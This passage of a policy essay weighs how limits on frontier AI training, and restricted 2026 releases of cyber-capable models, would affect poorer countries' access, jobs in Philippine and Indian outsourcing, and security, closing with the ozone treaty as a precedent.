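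Most of the causes predate AI. The World Bank reports that in sub-Saharan Africa, 68% of rural schools have no consistent internet connection and 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. Children who cannot read cannot use a tutor that works by text message. Many adults own a basic phone but not a smartphone, so developers have to reach them by voice call or text. In Mali, community health workers became more than twice as likely to complete their minimum number of home visits after engineers made their mobile app more reliable, which required no advance in AI.

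The gap in AI use nearly closes among firms that already have phones and computers. In the World Bank's surveys of India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of small formal firms used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. Firms that didn't use AI most often cited a lack of knowledge or the cost. But most people in poorer countries work on farms or in businesses too small for these surveys to cover. The BIS, a bank for central banks, concluded in *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) that gains from AI depend heavily on digital infrastructure, skills and institutions.

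A limit on training AI models would not change power lines or schools, but it could affect how well AI handles local languages and how much it costs. More than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income governments that answered a World Bank survey said poor support for local languages hindered their use of AI in public services. New general models have often handled small languages better than earlier models did, even without special training in them. If the training of new models halted, improvements would have to come from adapting existing ones, which requires collecting and paying for local text and speech.

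Philip Thigo has called for lower charges in poorer countries, where price is a barrier to using AI. A monthly ChatGPT subscription adds up to $240 a year, more than a fifth of average income in any country the World Bank classes as low-income. Free versions and tools such as Rori spare users that charge, but someone still pays for each answer. The World Bank warns that AI companies are selling below cost to gain customers, so the low prices of recent years may not last.

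A treaty could make that problem worse. Running costs have fallen partly because developers keep training small models that match the large ones of a year or two before. A cap that allowed small training runs would let costs keep falling for a while, but a ban on research into efficiency would slow the decline. Charging poorer countries less would help under any kind of restraint, and companies could do it now. They would have to stop customers in rich countries from buying at the Kenyan price, as drug companies have done with some success.

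### Benefits that nobody can test yet

The best argument that access to future AI matters more than all these trials concerns medicine. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them small children in Africa. If more capable AI brought a highly effective vaccine five years earlier, it could save up to three million lives, and a halt that prevented this would harm poorer nations far more than losing any tutoring programme. Drug companies have neglected diseases of the poor because the patients cannot pay enough to cover the research. If AI made research ten times cheaper, charities and middle-income governments could pay for much more of it themselves.

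The same argument applies to expertise. A country that needs ten thousand more doctors may take a generation to train them. Penda's assistant only helps a clinician who is already in the room. In a district with no clinicians, an AI system that could safely take a medical history by phone in Hausa, decide whether the patient needs a hospital and follow up afterwards would help much more than Penda's assistant. Nobody knows whether such a system would need a model slightly better than today's or one that advocates of restraint would consider dangerous.

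Several things reduce the expected loss without removing it. Narrow AI already helps scientists predict the shapes of proteins and search for drugs, and most proposals for restraint would allow that to continue. Discovery is also only one stage in producing a medicine. The World Bank gives the example of a drug company that uses AI to find new compounds but lacks the capacity to test them in people. After approval, somebody still has to make the medicine cheaply and get it to villages. Children still die of diarrhoea, although a packet of salts and sugar costing a few cents would save most of them. Better AI could speed up some of these stages too, though it would do less for clinics that lack refrigerators.

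Sceptics of the grander promises can also cite the World Bank. It said in a press release that AI could let developing countries do "in a decade what might otherwise take a century", but its economists admit in the overview of the underlying study that it is hard to find definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth or improving services at scale. Weak evidence in 2026 does not rule out large benefits by 2040, however. Electricity also took decades to raise productivity, because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around it.

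### What the growth estimates assume

Economists have tried to estimate these wider benefits. The World Bank's growth scenarios start from worldwide productivity growth of about 0.8% a year and add an AI effect from 2026 to 2039. The middle column below gives the extra growth each year, and the last column compounds it over those 14 years. The first row shows the lowest estimate the bank cites, and the other three are its scenarios.

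| Estimate | Extra productivity growth, percentage points a year | Extra output by 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cited | 0.07 | 1% |
| Midpoint of published studies | 0.6 | 9% |
| Optimistic | 1.0 | 15% |
| Transformative | 1.9 | 30% |

Some estimates depend more than others on better models. According to the World Bank, the studies behind the optimistic figure assume that AI abilities keep improving, that firms adopt AI widely and that most workers benefit. The bank attributes its transformative case to widespread adoption and bases the number on the fastest ten years of productivity growth on record. But the most ambitious projections it discusses also rely on AI to speed up scientific discovery, which would surely need better AI than today's. Most of the American studies instead assume a single rise in productivity spread over about ten years, and existing models might deliver much of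 that.

If a long halt left poorer nations with the midpoint gain instead of the transformative one, their output in 2039 would be about a sixth lower. In a country that would otherwise have had an income of $3,000 a head, that is about $500 a year per person. If they would otherwise have had only the optimistic gain, the loss would be about 5%.

These sums are probably too high for poorer countries. The World Bank applies the same productivity gain everywhere and calls that assumption especially optimistic for developing economies. It separately estimates that in the 2020s AI could at best raise potential growth (the fastest an economy can sustain without rising inflation) from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing economies, and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced ones. On those figures, rich countries would give up three times as much growth as poorer ones if they held AI back. But the smaller loss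 would hurt a family in Malawi more, and the estimates leave out any children whom a new vaccine might save.

The World Bank also argues that adoption will matter more to developing countries than technical progress. In its scenarios for 2035, rapid progress would multiply the share of their jobs that AI could affect by about four, while rapid adoption would multiply the share of people using AI by nearly 20. These multiples are hard to compare, because adoption starts from a very low level, which makes a large multiple easier to reach, and because one user with a reliable medical adviser may gain more than 20 users with a mediocre one. Better models also attract users. Still, the bank is probably right about the next few years, because a village without electricity, or without a chatbot that speaks its language, would gain little from a stronger model.

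If a two-year pause delayed even the transformative gains by two years, output in 2039 would be about 4% lower than without the pause. Much of that loss would be temporary if the gains later arrived in full. After ten or twenty years without better models, countries that had widely adopted the existing ones would have made most of the easy improvements, and a growing share of their losses would come from the medicines and medical advisers they had gone without.

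## Call centres in the Philippines and India: work that AI may remove

Some people in poorer nations would benefit if more capable AI were delayed. Millions of workers in Manila, Bangalore and other cities answer customers, process insurance claims and write software for companies in rich countries, and language models are good at much of this work. Unrestrained AI threatens these workers more than a limit on AI would. It also threatens a path to development through production, because the Philippines and India have built companies, skills and public revenue on exported office work.

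### From a phone line to a middle-class job

The trade grew quickly in the 1990s, when undersea cables made it cheap to send calls and data across oceans. An American bank could hire an English-speaking graduate in Manila for a fraction of an American wage, without the ports and railways that a factory would need. Indian programmers won many early contracts to repair old software before the year 2000, and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys grew from such work into global companies. The Philippines specialised in telephone calls, mostly in foreign-owned centres. Agents there often work through the night, when Americans are awake, but they usually earn more than shop assistants and can become trainers, managers or analysts.

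In 2025 the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion from exports, more than 8% of the country's output, according to SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*. Contact centres, which handle customers' calls and messages, provided 1.68 million of those jobs. India's technology industry employed 5.95 million people in the year to March 2026, according to IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative*, and its exports bring in well over $200 billion a year. India's job total includes far more software engineers than the Philippine one.

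### How automation can make a country poorer

Many poorer countries have little to sell abroad except cheap labour. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain how a technology that makes the world richer can make such a country poorer. In their model, the world combines capital (K) with labour (L) to produce output (Y):

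Y = Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

Capital receives a share α of income and labour receives the rest. The poorer country owns no capital and exports its labour, so the wage is also the price of its exports. Automation raises α because machines take over some of the workers' tasks. Output grows, which raises wages, but labour's share of it shrinks, which lowers them. A small rise in α lowers the wage if the ratio of capital to labour, K/L, is below e^(1/(1−α)), which is about 5.3 when α is 0.4.

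Suppose the world has three units of capital per worker, and capital's share of income (α) rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker increases by 12% and capital owners receive 40% more, but the wage falls by 7%. With ten units of capital per worker, the same change would raise the wage by 5%. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore don't claim that automation always hurts workers. Over decades, higher profits may also lead people to invest in more capital, raising wages again. But workers can remain worse off if something else, such as land, is scarce and its owners take the gain.

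Who receives the income matters as much as the total. Philippine contact centres earn about $20,000 a year per worker. If an American bank replaced one worker with software costing $5,000 a year, the bank would save $15,000, an AI company in California and its suppliers would receive $5,000, and the Philippines would lose the whole $20,000. If the bank and the worker were in the same country, the government could tax the gain and support the worker. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution does this across borders.

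Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI tends to concentrate profits in a few firms and countries, because a program is expensive to develop and almost free to copy. A company that has paid for software to replace well-paid Americans can sell it worldwide, including in places where wages were too low to justify developing it. Writing before ChatGPT appeared, they saw call centres as a possible new specialism for developing countries, but warned that services a company can outsource may be easier to automate.

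Factories are a less promising alternative than they used to be. The economist Dani Rodrik found in *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) that manufacturing's share of jobs now peaks earlier and at much lower incomes than it did in today's rich countries. In a 2013 article, he wrote that manufacturing began to shrink in Britain and the United States at incomes of $9,000 to $11,000 a head (at 1990 prices), but at about $5,000 in Brazil and $2,000 in India. Asian exporters of manufactured goods mostly escaped this trend. For countries that had not developed through manufacturing, office services looked like another way to earn foreign money and employ large numbers of people. If AI removes that option too, a country such as Kenya, which hopes to follow the Philippines, will have few others.

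### Have the losses begun?

Philippine contact centres added 60,000 jobs in 2025, a rise of 4%, and their revenue grew by 7%, according to SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI*. These figures come from the industry's association, which has an interest in sounding confident. But J.C. Punongbayan, a Filipino economist, also wrote in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the industry was still expanding in November. He thought the difficulty was in creating entry-level jobs.

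The industry has lowered its hopes, however. Its plan for 2028 aimed at 2.5 million jobs and $59 billion in revenue, according to Daily Tribune's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). In September 2026 IBPAP, the association for the whole Philippine industry, presented two new scenarios, which appear in Daily Tribune's *IBPAP unveils 2028 strategy for AI, jobs and higher-value services* (2026):

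| | 2025 | 2028, slower growth | 2028, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.3 billion | $43.3 billion | $50.5 billion |
| Jobs | 1.89 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
| Revenue per job | $21,300 | $23,400 | $23,600 |

Even the faster scenario has 360,000 fewer jobs than the old target. Revenue per job rises by about 10% in both scenarios, so the difference between them comes from how much work foreign clients send. With revenue per job rising at that rate, the industry must increase its sales by about 3% a year to keep its present workforce.

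India's five largest outsourcing companies lost a combined 7,389 employees in the year to March 2026, after adding 12,718 the year before, IANS reported. TCS alone shrank by 23,460, according to Business Standard's *Top 5 IT cos' net hiring down for FY26; uncertainties to continue*, so the other four together grew by about 16,000. AI was one reason for TCS's restructuring, which included more than 12,000 layoffs. But clients worldwide were also cutting technology spending, and conflict in West Asia made companies more cautious about hiring.

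Some work has moved from the big outsourcers to global capability centres, offices in India that foreign companies own and staff themselves instead of paying a firm such as TCS. Foreign companies are opening more of these centres, which account for a large part of the 135,000 jobs that India's technology industry added in the year, according to Business Today's *IT industry likely to hire 135,000 employees in FY26, projects Nasscom*. Nasscom is the industry's association. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that the five big companies then grew by 16,055 people between April and September, although demand remained weak.

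Beginners have more reason to worry than these totals suggest, because companies can shrink without dismissing anyone. About 12% to 14% of the staff at large Indian firms leave each year, according to The New Indian Express' *Indian IT firms hire freshers as automation trims overall workforce*. At that rate, a firm that stopped hiring would lose about a quarter of its workforce in two years, which would hurt graduates looking for a first job. TCS usually hires about 40,000 graduates a year but plans to hire 25,000 this year. Across India, demand for technology workers rose by 10% in a year while entry-level openings declined, according to IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026).

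Job advertisements give better evidence of AI's part in this, because researchers can compare occupations within one economy. The World Bank reports that generative AI reduced Indian advertisements for the white-collar jobs it can most easily do without human help, and that beginners suffered most. Freelancers may have lost more. One big online platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. But that figure comes from a single company, and the bank also cites studies in which AI increased outsourcing by making workers more productive, or had no measurable effect. Beginners and freelancers have probably already lost some work to AI, but weak demand could explain much of the decline at the big Indian firms.

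India could also lose income before it loses many jobs. Clients are demanding steep price cuts, and outsourcers are starting to charge for results instead of hours, according to Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026). Charging for results could let Indian companies keep some of the gain from automation. If AI halves the cost of solving a problem, a firm that charges $100 per problem makes more profit, while a firm that charges by the hour has fewer hours to sell. But the extra profit lasts only until clients negotiate a lower price.

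Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University, who studies AI's effects across countries, expects much worse. He estimates that India will lose a net of nearly 2 million jobs in five years, equal to a third of the technology industry's workforce, according to Business Standard's *How to embrace AI*. The employment figures so far show nothing close to that, though they mostly reflect how companies used earlier, weaker models.

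### Two sets of World Bank figures

Estimates of how many jobs AI could automate vary even within the World Bank. Its press release for the *World Development Report* puts the share at 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. In the report's foreword, Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, puts the shares at less than a tenth and more than a third, respectively.

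| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| AI could make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Both together | 20.7% | 32.9% |
| Gill's figures for automation | under 10% | over 33% |

The figures for poorer countries are compatible, since 4.5% is less than a tenth, but those for rich countries are not. Adding the jobs that AI could make more productive brings the rich countries' share close to a third, but raises the poorer countries' share to twice Gill's limit. He may have compared the narrow measure for poorer countries with the broad one for rich countries, but he cites no source to confirm this. The press release's figures are safer to use because they match the main text of the study, where the bank's economists explain how they reached them.

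Researchers make such estimates by breaking occupations into tasks and having human experts or a language model judge which tasks AI could do. They treat jobs with high exposure as candidates for automation, and those with medium exposure as jobs in which AI would mainly help. The World Bank warns that exposure is different from actual use, that the judgements are partly subjective and that the method misses new kinds of work.

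A share of 4.5% can also make the danger look smaller than it is. If it applied to all of the roughly 3 billion people who work in low- and middle-income countries, it would mean 135 million jobs, compared with about 85 million in rich countries. In the Philippines, exported office work employs only about 4% of workers but accounts for more than 8% of the country's output. The estimates also cover only jobs that exist today, so they leave out, for example, the call centre job a young Kenyan would have taken in 2035.

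### Would restraint protect this work?

Under a cap on training, companies could still replace staff with the models they already have. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built on an OpenAI model was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later Klarna began hiring people again because the quality of its service had suffered, but such an assistant could still handle the many customers who need only a password or a delivery date. IBPAP attributes the slow spread of AI in Philippine firms to old computer systems, poor data, security worries, a lack of skilled staff and doubts about whether it pays. Companies could solve these problems without a better frontier model, so replacement could continue for years after a cap.

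Developers could also make cheaper models without breaking the cap. According to the World Bank, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. Microsoft trained the 2024 model, Phi-3-mini, on 3.3 trillion tokens. That took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

A shortage of chips would not save many jobs either. Suppose a customer's call uses 5,000 tokens on a model with 70 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 7 × 10¹⁴ operations, or less than two seconds of an H100's time. If each of the 1.68 million Philippine agents took 50 calls a day, about 1,700 chips could handle the computation for all their calls. Processing speech, checking answers and covering busy hours might raise the number twentyfold, to 34,000, but the largest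 data centres hold more chips than that.

Restraint would mainly delay job losses that require more reliable AI. A bank may let today's AI explain a charge but not decide a disputed fraud claim or calm a customer who has lost her savings. Experienced agents who handle these harder calls would keep their jobs longer under a cap. Software engineers could expect less protection, because technology already generates a big part of the code, as Nasscom's chair Sindhu Gangadharan says.

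A slowdown of a year or two would still help if governments and employers used the time. Korinek and Stiglitz note that slow change gives people a chance to adjust. With so many employees leaving each year, firms could move the rest into other work with few layoffs. Jack Madrid, then IBPAP's outgoing head, said the industry's strategy had already shifted from adding workers to building skills for AI and more valuable work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). But one of IBPAP's main training programmes has reached only 25,500 people, about one for every 75 workers in the industry.

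Rules about how companies use AI, such as a right for customers to speak to a person, would protect jobs more directly than limits on training AI. But politicians in rich countries write such rules for their own workers. A bill that American senators introduced in 2025 would let callers ask for an agent in the United States and would deny new federal grants to companies that move call centres abroad. The bill might protect some American jobs, but call centre workers in the Philippines could lose theirs because of it even if AI never improved.

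### New jobs that depend on AI

AI is also creating export work. IBPAP expects growth in running AI systems, evaluating models and preparing data, and the Philippine contact-centre association lists new occupations such as AI trainer and prompt engineer. Neither has published a count of these jobs. Nasscom estimates Indian companies earned $10 billion to $12 billion from AI work in the year to March 2026. Its president, Rajesh Nambiar, put AI's share of revenue at 5% or 6% at most, and some of that probably replaced revenue from older projects.

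Restraint would hurt some of these workers. People who label data or grade answers for frontier developers help train new models, so a halt would take away their customers. Engineers who adapt existing models for banks and hospitals could continue, and might get more work, since clients would have less reason to wait for the next model. In 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz saw a growing market for labelling images, but their warning that outsourced services may be easier to automate applies to this work too.

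Far more Indian jobs depend on exporting services than on building national models. Even if Sarvam employed 10,000 people, a large number for an AI laboratory, that would be less than 0.2% of India's technology workforce. A government that cared only about employment might therefore forgo training a larger Sarvam model if doing so slowed the automation of office work. But a cap on training would do little for the graduates whom TCS is no longer hiring, because existing models can do much of the work that beginners do.

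## Limited releases in 2026: access that suppliers can withhold

An Indian outsourcing firm that moves its staff onto AI tools depends on a foreign model as well as foreign clients. Until 2026 that dependence looked fairly harmless, because AI companies competed to sell their best models to almost anyone who could pay. Then, within six months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced a model whose hacking capabilities they thought too dangerous for an ordinary launch, and each chose who could use those capabilities first.

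### Who got the models first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers acquired similar tools. It gave access to 11 partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 unnamed organisations that maintain important software. It also wrote that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", which would not reassure a bank in Nairobi hoping for access.

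Access widened in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This took the model "beyond the US and UK", according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Anthropic did not name the countries, but Business Today (2026) reported that India was one of them.

Security teams have been able to apply for the newer Mythos models since 6 October through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers. The lowest is open even to individuals with a paid account and a passport or national identity card, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle tier is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission, and applicants need evidence such as a recognised security certificate. The top tier covers the riskiest tests of power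 grids and interbank payment systems. Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government, so an African central bank that needed this tier would have to satisfy officials in Washington. Most organisations that only defend such systems don't need it.

OpenAI restricted what GPT-6 Astra could be used for more than who could use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Paying customers were due to get Astra within days of its launch on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but with safeguards against such work. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity, and planned to widen that access later through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. It did not say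 which countries the testers came from. OpenAI has also offered American federal, state, local and tribal governments its tools, including Astra, with no licence fee and half-price usage.

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The first users were "trusted cyber defenders" in its Fairwind programme, who were to get a version without the usual cyber safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", as BOL News reported in *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Paying developers and subscribers were to get access next, but Google gave no date for a general release. It was also in a voluntary scheme that lets the US government see models early.

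Price was not the main barrier to using any of these models. If a bank's security team had a model read 100 million tokens of code and write 10 million tokens of analysis, the bank would pay $3,750 at Anthropic's rates for Mythos Preview or $300 at Google's introductory rates for Argon. Even a small bank could afford either amount, but it would still need the supplier to grant it access.

### Requests from India

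Indian companies asked for access to Mythos almost immediately. Vijay Shekhar Sharma, who heads the parent company of the payment app Paytm, described an urgent call with Anthropic to find out when there would be "a second list", according to Business Standard's *Nervous Indian fintech firms push Anthropic for early access to Mythos*. The payment companies Razorpay and Pine Labs also asked for access.

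The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's instant-payment network, also sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model, together with a few banks. NDTV reported in *RBI In Talks With Banks To Assess Risks Posed By Anthropic's Mythos* that one person familiar with the matter doubted they would succeed. Anthropic kept the model on tightly controlled servers in the United States, and testing it on Indian data there could be difficult. India's own rules may have been part of the difficulty, because since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store transaction data only in India.

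The Reserve Bank consulted the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England and sent advisories to Indian financial firms. Its deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the bank was fully equipped to handle the threat, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*, though a central banker would probably say this in public whether or not it was true. Business Today's report suggests that some Indian organisations were offered Mythos in June, subject to security checks, but it is unclear whether NPCI or the payment companies were among them.

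There is little evidence from outside India. In *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, passed on Anthropic's instructions for applying for access, but this doesn't show that any Thai organisation received it. In April, FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide* (2026) pointed out that nobody knew whether the protection would reach the microlenders, mobile-money operators and community banks that serve poor people. Many of these institutions can't afford to build such defences themselves.

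### When attackers have the better tools

To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw in the software and write code that exploits it, which used to take rare skill. The defender has to find the flaw first, write a patch that fixes it, and install the patch on every machine. Better AI may not change the balance much if both sides get it, but if only the attacker does, a bank can lose its customers' money through a flaw that its own staff had no means of finding.

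Poorer countries get some protection without using the restricted models. When the Linux Foundation's engineers fix a flaw, users in Malawi can install the patch too. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced Anthropic's later offer of $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Help Net Security reports that the security company Wiz uses Argon to scan critical public infrastructure for free, and Google says the model found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

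But nobody in California is likely to check the code that a Kenyan lender wrote for its own mobile app. Patches also put slow users at risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A ministry that takes three months to install a patch may be in more danger during those months than it was before the patch was released.

Anthropic's way of choosing partners also worked against small countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on NPCI could easily affect that many. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so an attack on even its largest payment system would be unlikely to reach that number, although Kenyans rely on mobile money at least as heavily as Americans rely on any one bank.

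The delay matters because attackers could get similar models elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. On that forecast, a partner that started in April had 8 to 14 months to prepare, while a bank that could first apply in October had 2 to 8 months.

The developers reply that a wider release would have armed attackers sooner. According to Fortune (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI wanted to help companies prevent attacks without empowering attackers. Anthropic wrote in June that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for general release. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April,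 criminals would have had it while thousands of flaws were still unfixed, and the organisations slowest to install patches, many of them in poorer countries, would probably have suffered most.

That is a good argument for checking users carefully, and on balance the companies were right not to release these abilities to everyone. It is a weaker argument for starting with American users. Anthropic had a practical reason to start there, since American companies write much of the software used worldwide. But an engineer at NPCI is no more likely to misuse these abilities than one at JPMorganChase, and NPCI needed to check its systems just as urgently.

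### Three weeks in June

In April the supplier had decided who could use its model, but on 12 June the US government made that decision. Citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Mythos 5 was already restricted, but Fable 5 was an ordinary commercial product. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration it saw, this method had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

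Anthropic couldn't apply the order to foreigners alone, so it switched both models off for everyone for almost three weeks, as Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) recounts in *Explained*. Users in the US lost access too, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to "a set of US organizations", according to its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so the overseas partners who had joined ten days earlier still had that older model.

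A second order might affect foreigners more heavily. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A company that did so could obey a similar order without disrupting service to its American customers, who would then have less reason to complain.

A cut-off could stop ordinary work at outsourcers and banks. Anthropic has announced that the outsourcer TCS will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees. Lenders can use AI to judge loan applications, detect fraud and handle complaints. Viswanathan and Wadehra, in *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI*, write that most regulated Indian lenders using AI for these tasks rely on products built on American models. The two lawyers add that contracts with frontier developers typically make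 an exception for government orders, so a bank that lost its model to such an order would probably get no compensation.

### Open models and second suppliers

A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it no matter what its maker or any foreign official later decides. Some customers turned to such models during the June shutdown. Aishwarya Lakshmi T reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

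Viswanathan and Wadehra doubt that Indian banks could bring their AI in-house, because the banks haven't bought the hardware and renting it would cost too much. That seems too pessimistic for large banks, which could afford the sixteen H100s that many of the leading open models need, plus the extra chips needed to serve all their customers. Small lenders could share a machine.

Open models give the least protection in cybersecurity, where they trail the best closed models by six or seven months. Attackers can download the same weights and remove the safeguards.

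The World Bank advises developing countries to buy from several suppliers and to keep their systems interchangeable. A bank that followed this advice would send its requests through a common interface instead of one supplier's own, keep its data and instructions in forms that any model can read, and regularly test a second model on real cases. It could then switch quickly if its main supplier went bankrupt or doubled the price. The Reserve Bank already requires Indian banks to consider alternative providers when they plan for emergencies.

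A second supplier helps less if the same event could cut off both. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But if there is a 3% chance that one government cuts off both, the chance of losing both is at least 3%, and a third supplier under the same government would hardly reduce it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so the bank needs a second supplier outside the United States, such as Mistral in France, or an open model on its own machines. Having several suppliers would not have helped NPCI in April, because nobody was selling what it wanted.

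### What China offers

China presents itself as the alternative, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July it courted poorer nations with training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over global AI rules, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026). Delegates warned that fragmented rules could isolate emerging markets and leave advanced computing concentrated in rich economies. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, argued that countries must be able to seize AI's opportunities before they regulate it, and said Mongolia was ready to develop AI with other countries, including China.

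China also wants an international body for this work, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which it proposed in 2025 and hopes to base in Shanghai. Training and shared infrastructure would be useful to many members. But the organisation would protect them against a cut-off only if it gave them a right to continued supply that they could enforce against China itself. A forum for cooperation does not create that right. Xi Jinping could end cheap AI services as abruptly as he ended the building of coal plants abroad.

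But he could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Chinese open models therefore protect their users from being cut off by Beijing as well as Washington, and a country can use them without joining anything. India is unlikely to run its payments on Chinese servers, but an Indian bank could run a Chinese model on its own servers after checking it for hidden faults.

### Is dependence itself a loss?

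For most uses, access that a supplier can revoke is worth somewhat less than guaranteed access and far more than none. Suppose a foreign model saves a bank $10 million a year and an open model would save it half as much. If the bank had to use the open model for three weeks, it would lose about $290,000, plus the trouble of switching. A school with an AI tutor could also manage with a weaker model for a while. Security is an exception, because a thief may need only one night without the better model in place.

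A national model is a partial remedy, because it gives a country security only where it is good enough for the job. Sarvam's models would remain available if an American order cut off access to American ones, and they could do a good deal of a bank's routine work. But they are unlikely to find flaws that only the strongest models can find, and Sarvam would still need foreign chips to train their successors.

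Dependence does not always mean a loss of development either, since every country depends on others for AI. American developers need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but the Netherlands and Taiwan also need American customers, software and chip designs. Most poorer nations have nothing comparable to withhold. India has some bargaining power, because it is the second-largest market for Claude and Anthropic has opened an office in Bangalore, but Malawi has almost none. If Malawi's government built tax collection or hospital records around a model that a foreign company or government could withdraw, and no substitute worked well enough, Malawians would lose some control over their own development even while the service ran perfectly. An enforceable guarantee of access could restore much of that control, even if Malawi had no model of its own.

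Companies and officials caused these losses by restricting who could use new models while training continued. A cap on training would affect poorer nations differently because, if it held, attackers would not get stronger models either. An agreement that let a few companies keep building more capable models but restricted who could use them might be more dangerous for a bank in Nairobi than one that stopped everyone from building them.

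## The ozone treaty: buying substitutes or learning to make them

A treaty that limits a technology can promise poorer countries something in return. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Some developing countries wanted to make the replacement chemicals themselves, not just buy them at a fair price. An Indian company did not manage to make the most important one until 2006.

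### Makers and buyers of CFCs

Most of the chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, drove aerosol sprays, expanded foam and cleaned circuit boards. Halons, a related group, put out fires. Under the original treaty, industrialised countries had to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years before doing the same. In London in 1990, governments replaced the halving with a complete phase-out, which gave developing countries until 2010 to stop using CFCs.

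CFCs resembled coal in that many countries could make them. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) reports that nine developing and 13 industrialised countries had CFC plants in 1986, but that the industrialised countries' larger plants produced roughly 95% of the world's output.

Thailand had no CFC plants, but its electronics exporters needed CFCs. It joined the treaty in 1989. Had it stayed out, it would have lost its supplies, because members could not sell CFCs to outsiders. India and China made their own CFCs, so they could hold out for better terms. Indian companies had bought the technology only in the late 1980s, for $1.5 million, and had built more capacity than their home market needed. India joined in 1992, mainly because it expected money and technology, according to a case study in a United Nations collection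 by Jha and Hoffmann, *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. The hope of exporting CFCs to other members was probably another reason.

During the negotiations, the Indian government wanted to make technology transfer mandatory, because private Western companies owned the alternatives and might refuse to share them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that industrialised countries saw this as "environmental blackmail", according to a 2013 opinion piece in The Hindu. China then softened its position, and India did not get the clause.

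### The London terms

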